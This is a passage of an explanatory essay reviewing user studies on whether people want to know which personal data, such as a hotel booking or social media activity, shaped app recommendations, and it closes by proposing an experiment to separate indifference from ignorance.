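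If two data sources may overlap, researchers can create accounts for each combination: both sources, only the first, only the second, and neither. This is difficult when they don't know which sources overlap or can't fake one of them. A believable location history requires a phone that moves around a city for weeks, whereas a booking email takes a minute to send.

Comparing paired accounts also can't show how much data from a supplier contract influenced the list. Both accounts receive the same ratings from Yelp or the same listings from another supplier, so any effect of that data cancels out. This helps researchers who are studying the hotel booking, because a change of supplier affects both accounts equally. To measure the supplier's influence, someone would have to run the same request with and without its data, which only the company that operates the app can do.

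## What users know, want and do with explanations

Researchers can use test accounts to find out whether a hotel booking changed a list of recommended restaurants, but they can't use them to learn whether travellers would want to know. One view is that few people would care, because a bad restaurant recommendation does little harm. Another is that people seem indifferent mainly because they don't know which data an app uses. This matters to companies and regulators because low demand would be a poor reason to withhold explanations from users who didn't know there was anything to explain.

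What people say they want from explanations is easy to confuse with what they understand or do. A traveller might ask for an explanation, misread it and never open another. Interviews and surveys mostly record what people say they want. Researchers need questions with right answers to test understanding, and they need to observe people to study their behaviour.

### A right to know, but little curiosity

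In *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues studied a Chinese platform that recommends restaurants, travel and entertainment. In April and May 2021 they interviewed 20 users and 10 of the engineers, product managers and software architects who work on such recommendations.

The researchers listed 11 of the 20 users as unconcerned about the system's transparency. One of them, a counsellor, said the recommendations couldn't affect his major interests and he only wanted a precise list. A software engineer outside this group said it didn't matter if an item moved up or down a little, so he would probably not care why a Thai restaurant came second instead of third. The interviewees showed so little interest in controlling the system that the researchers dropped control from the values they examined.

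One student said she had "the right to know what personal information [the system] uses", but she didn't care how the algorithm worked. She and three other users thought transparency about data mattered more than transparency about the algorithm, because the data was theirs and the algorithm belonged to the company.

One of those four was also among the 11 who were unconcerned about transparency. Two others among the 11 worried about companies sharing data with each other, which one of them, a software engineer, called "terrifying". She would have counted as indifferent in a survey that covered only "transparency".

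The unconcerned users also included an algorithm researcher, so ignorance of how recommender systems work can't explain all the indifference. But she said she didn't know what information this system used. She wanted the company to be open when a recommendation went wrong, so she could tell incompetence from an attempt to make money. An explanation available on request would meet that need better than one beside every result.

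The platform already attached short explanations to its recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users hadn't noticed them or found them uninformative. These labels praise the food without mentioning the user's data, so the lack of interest in them is weak evidence about whether users want to know which of their data shaped a recommendation. One engineer feared that describing every stage of the ranking would overwhelm users. That is a good reason to leave out that detail, but an app could still name the data it used in a single line.

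Chen and colleagues interviewed a small group of people aged 20 to 40 but didn't show them which of their own data had shaped a recommendation, so the interviews can't establish whether the 11 would have remained unconcerned if they had seen it.

### Judging what an app had inferred

In *Where You Go Matters*, Baron and Musolesi (2020) showed people inferences drawn from their own location data. Their iPhone app, TrackingAdvisor, continuously recorded users' locations, identified the places they had visited and inferred interests and traits from those places. Of the 81 people who installed it, 69 took part unpaid for at least two weeks. Participants confirmed their visits, then rated how relevant and important each inference was, and how sensitive it would be if shared with third parties such as advertisers.

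Participants rated 17% of the inferences very sensitive, 47% somewhat sensitive and 36% not sensitive. The share rated very sensitive was much higher for health (61%) and socio-economic status (58%), but few participants rated inferences in these categories. Only eight rated inferences about health, compared with 53 for food and drink.

Participants considered most topics of interest non-sensitive, except religion and health. This supports the view that restaurant recommendations are low-stakes, but where someone eats can reveal more than their taste in food. Regular visits to kosher or halal restaurants might suggest a person's religion, and someone who doesn't mind an app recording where they eat might object to it inferring their religion. Participants also disagreed widely about what was sensitive, so no single default setting would have suited them all.

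TrackingAdvisor explained each inference about a user by listing the places it was based on and how often the user had visited each one. With such a list, a traveller could tap "likes Thai food" and see the four restaurants behind that inference. Baron and Musolesi report that 39% of users found these explanations useful and 55% found them very useful.

This is the most direct evidence here that people value provenance when they can see it. Still, people who volunteer to let researchers track them and then review the results are probably more curious than most. The app also made no recommendations, so its users weren't trying to choose a restaurant when they read the explanations. Their ratings don't show whether they understood the inferences better or would have changed a setting.

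Baron and Musolesi also describe an earlier study by Shih and colleagues, which found that people were more willing to share information about their situation with phone apps when an app either stated its purpose clearly or gave no purpose at all. A vague purpose reminded them of the risk and made them reluctant. If restaurant apps have the same effect, a company that says nothing about its data sources could meet less resistance than one that says it "may use" data from other services. Users would then seem indifferent partly because the company had told them nothing.

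### Learning that Yelp hides reviews

Few people can object to a system they don't know exists. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem on Yelp in *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*. Yelp's filter moves reviews it classifies as unreliable to a separate page, but logged-in reviewers still saw their own filtered reviews in the normal place, as if everyone could read them.

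The researchers interviewed 15 Yelp users, nine of whom had at least one filtered review. Only three of the 15 knew that Yelp filtered reviews. The researchers then used a tool they had built to show participants which of their reviews Yelp had filtered. Six said they would change how they wrote to get past the filter, for instance by adding photos or more detail. Seven said they would use Yelp less or stop using it.

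Eslami and colleagues also analysed 458 posts by 242 people on Yelp's own discussion forums. They counted how many people in the two groups together questioned or defended each aspect of the filter:

| Aspect of the filter | People who questioned it | People who defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp filters reviews | 33 | 32 |
| Yelp hides the fact that it does so | 24 | 0 |
| How the filter works | 60 | 23 |
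| Yelp keeps its workings secret | 19 | 4 |

People were almost evenly divided about whether Yelp should filter reviews, but nobody defended hiding the filtering. Travellers might feel the same way about personal data, such as a hotel booking. They could be happy for an app to use it but still object to finding out by accident.

Yelp's reviewers had more at stake than a person choosing dinner, because they had spent time writing reviews that their audience never saw. Business owners, who could lose income when the filter removed good reviews, were more likely to question it. Members of Yelp's "elite" programme, who received free food and invitations to social events, were more likely to defend it. The forum users had chosen to discuss the filter, so their complaints aren't evidence of how common such views were among Yelp users.

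The researchers didn't check whether anyone left Yelp, so the interviewees may not have followed through on their plans. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Online Reviews* (2024) describes a study of actual behaviour. In 2010 Yelp released a video explaining how its filter worked and why it was necessary. To separate the video's effect from wider trends, the study's researchers compared the change in Yelp's reviews with the change in TripAdvisor's over the same period. Relative to TripAdvisor's, Yelp's reviews became fewer, shorter and more negative.

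This is stronger evidence of behaviour than a stated intention, although another change at Yelp in the same period could have contributed. It also gives companies a reason to hesitate to explain their systems honestly, because this may discourage the people whose contributions they need. Yelp's disclosure seems to have influenced some reviewers without reaching many others. Years after the video, 12 of the 15 people Eslami and colleagues interviewed hadn't known about the filter.

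### Rejecting data from social media

*When Recommender Systems Snoop into Social Media, Users Trust them Less* (Sun, Drivas and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing how people react to a particular data source. The experiment randomly assigned 341 people to six versions of a system that recommended fitness plans. The system based its advice on people of similar age, gender and ethnicity, on people with similar exercise preferences, or on the user's own preferences. Each of these three methods had one version that used data from the app and another that used data from social media.

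Participants preferred advice based on their own stated preferences. Using social media data raised privacy concerns and made people feel the system threatened their identity. Sun and colleagues also let half the participants switch to another method. This choice increased trust because it gave people a greater sense of control and reduced their privacy concerns.

*App users wary of health and fitness recommendations based on social media* (2023), a press release about the experiment, reports that more than 96% of participants with the option to switch abandoned the method based on fitness content they had viewed or liked on social media. If the groups were equal in size, the number of people behind that percentage was about

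341 / (6 × 2) ≈ 28

so 27 of 28 people switching would produce it. That is still a striking result for a group this small. Some people may have switched out of curiosity, however, and the release doesn't give the corresponding figure for the methods that used only data from the app.

The experiment shows that the source of data can matter to people even when the purpose stays the same. Travellers may still accept the use of a hotel booking from Gmail, because health is more sensitive than dinner, and the address of tonight's hotel is more obviously relevant to a restaurant search than an old "like" is to a fitness plan. Sun and colleagues studied people's reactions to particular methods, so their results don't show how many users would have asked about the source unprompted.

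### Who answers a public consultation

The European Commission held a public consultation while preparing the Digital Services Act and received 2,863 valid responses between June and September 2020. One of its two open questions about recommender systems asked whether people could get enough information about why a platform had recommended products, videos, articles or accounts to them. In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, Ruohonen (2023) counted 583 answers that called the information insufficient and 58 that called it partly or fully sufficient.

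That is 91% dissatisfaction among the answers he could classify, but he could classify answers from less than a quarter of respondents. People who are content with their recommendations also have little reason to fill in a government questionnaire. Companies, lobby groups and civil society organisations took part as well as individuals. Some respondents submitted identical answers about disinformation in several languages, which Ruohonen thinks may indicate an organised campaign. Regulators therefore can't use the figure to estimate what share of Europeans want better explanations.

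The answers are more useful as a record of what people wonder about. One respondent asked whether an e-book seller had based a recommendation on purchase details passed on by their bank. Another thought some recommendations came from a spouse's shopping, and several suspected that their phones were listening to them. Many correctly guessed that companies used cookies and browsing histories. Some had deleted cookies or requested their data under the GDPR, but were disappointed by the results.

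These people wanted to know where the data came from, and some had tried to find out. Others said they ignored recommendations or didn't care about them. The consultation does not show how common either attitude is.

### What people did with more control

Fabbri reports two trials that observed what people do with explanations and controls on a short-video platform built for research. Each recommended video came with a reason, such as the user's apparent interest in its topic. Users could rate videos, say why they disliked them, adjust how often topics appeared, or change how much the system relied on their preferences.

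The first trial analysed data from 33 people, all but one of them aged 20 to 30. They watched ten rounds of ten videos, and in the fifth and sixth rounds the platform prompted them to try the controls. They used the controls actively at first, then slightly less often. The prompts increased use, but it fell again when the prompts stopped. Afterwards, 27 people said they were willing to use such controls.

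People's ratings of individual controls didn't always match their behaviour either. They gave low ratings to the five-star scale and the menu of reasons for disliking a video, but after the prompts they used both about as often as the topic chart and sliders, one of the most popular features in the survey. The chart was the second most liked control but also the most disliked.

People may have used the controls less because they lost interest, or because they had already set their preferences correctly and had no reason to keep adjusting them. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether people were satisfied with their recommendations.

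In the first trial, 24 of the 33 participants said that the controls helped them understand the recommendation process, and 26 felt better able to recognise how recommendations directed their attention. But everyone had the controls, so there was no comparison group. Watching 100 videos and answering questions about recommendations might have made people feel better informed even without the controls.

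The second trial, with 20 YouTube users in the EU, offers a rough check on that feeling. Fifteen said they understood how the process worked, but only ten said the recommendations had changed as they expected when they used the controls. Some may have misunderstood the controls, while others may have understood them but received poor recommendations because the platform had a limited choice of videos.

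Half of the participants in the second trial had a researcher to guide them, while the others relied on written instructions. Seven of the ten guided users gave mostly positive answers to the general questions, compared with three of the ten unguided users. The guidance may have improved their understanding, but people may also be kinder about a system after spending an hour with someone who worked on it. A test with correct answers would have helped separate the two effects.

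### Separating indifference from ignorance

Some evidence suggests that many people don't want a detailed explanation of an ordinary recommendation. Some users of the Chinese app said so, and participants in Fabbri's first trial used the controls slightly less over time, although most said they were willing to use them. Limited interest is reasonable when choosing dinner, since reading about the ranking may take longer than scrolling to the next restaurant.

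Users seem to care more about knowing when data has come from somewhere unexpected than about knowing how a ranking works. Low stakes don't explain why two of the Chinese users who were unconcerned about transparency still worried about companies sharing data, or why nearly everyone in one small group rejected fitness advice based on their social media activity. But the evidence that users want to know about unexpected sources comes mostly from small or self-selected groups, and some of it concerns health, so the demand may be weaker for restaurant recommendations.

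Provenance could be valuable even if users rarely look at it. Most diners never ask which dishes contain nuts, but a restaurant should be able to answer the few who do. A traveller might ignore the sources behind a hundred lists of recommendations but want to see them when an app recommends a clinic's café after a private medical appointment.

Researchers could test the two explanations for indifference with a randomised experiment on consenting volunteers who have connected their email to a restaurant app. One group would see an ordinary list. A second would see the same list with an accurate note that a hotel booking had moved the Thai restaurant up. Because any new note might attract attention, a third group would instead see an equally long note about the source of the restaurant's rating. Within each group, half would choose a restaurant for an everyday dinner and half for a meal with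 a guest who has a severe food allergy.

The researchers would record who asked for more details or changed a setting. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change in the experiment | If low stakes cause the indifference | If ignorance causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The app names the booking for an everyday dinner | Little change in behaviour | More people ask for details or change settings |
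| The meal matters more, but the app doesn't name the booking | More people ask for details | Little change, because people still don't know about the booking |

Both causes could apply, in which case each change would have some effect. The researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought of the app's use of the booking, because someone who read the note and left Gmail connected might approve of the connection, not care, or have failed to find the setting.

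To test understanding, the researchers could ask participants which restaurant would have come first without the booking, then have the company rerun the ranking without it to find the correct answer. If people who saw the note did no better than those who didn't, the note didn't help them understand the booking's influence, even if they said it was clear. The experiment should also last several weeks, since interest may fade, as use of the controls did in Fabbri's first trial.
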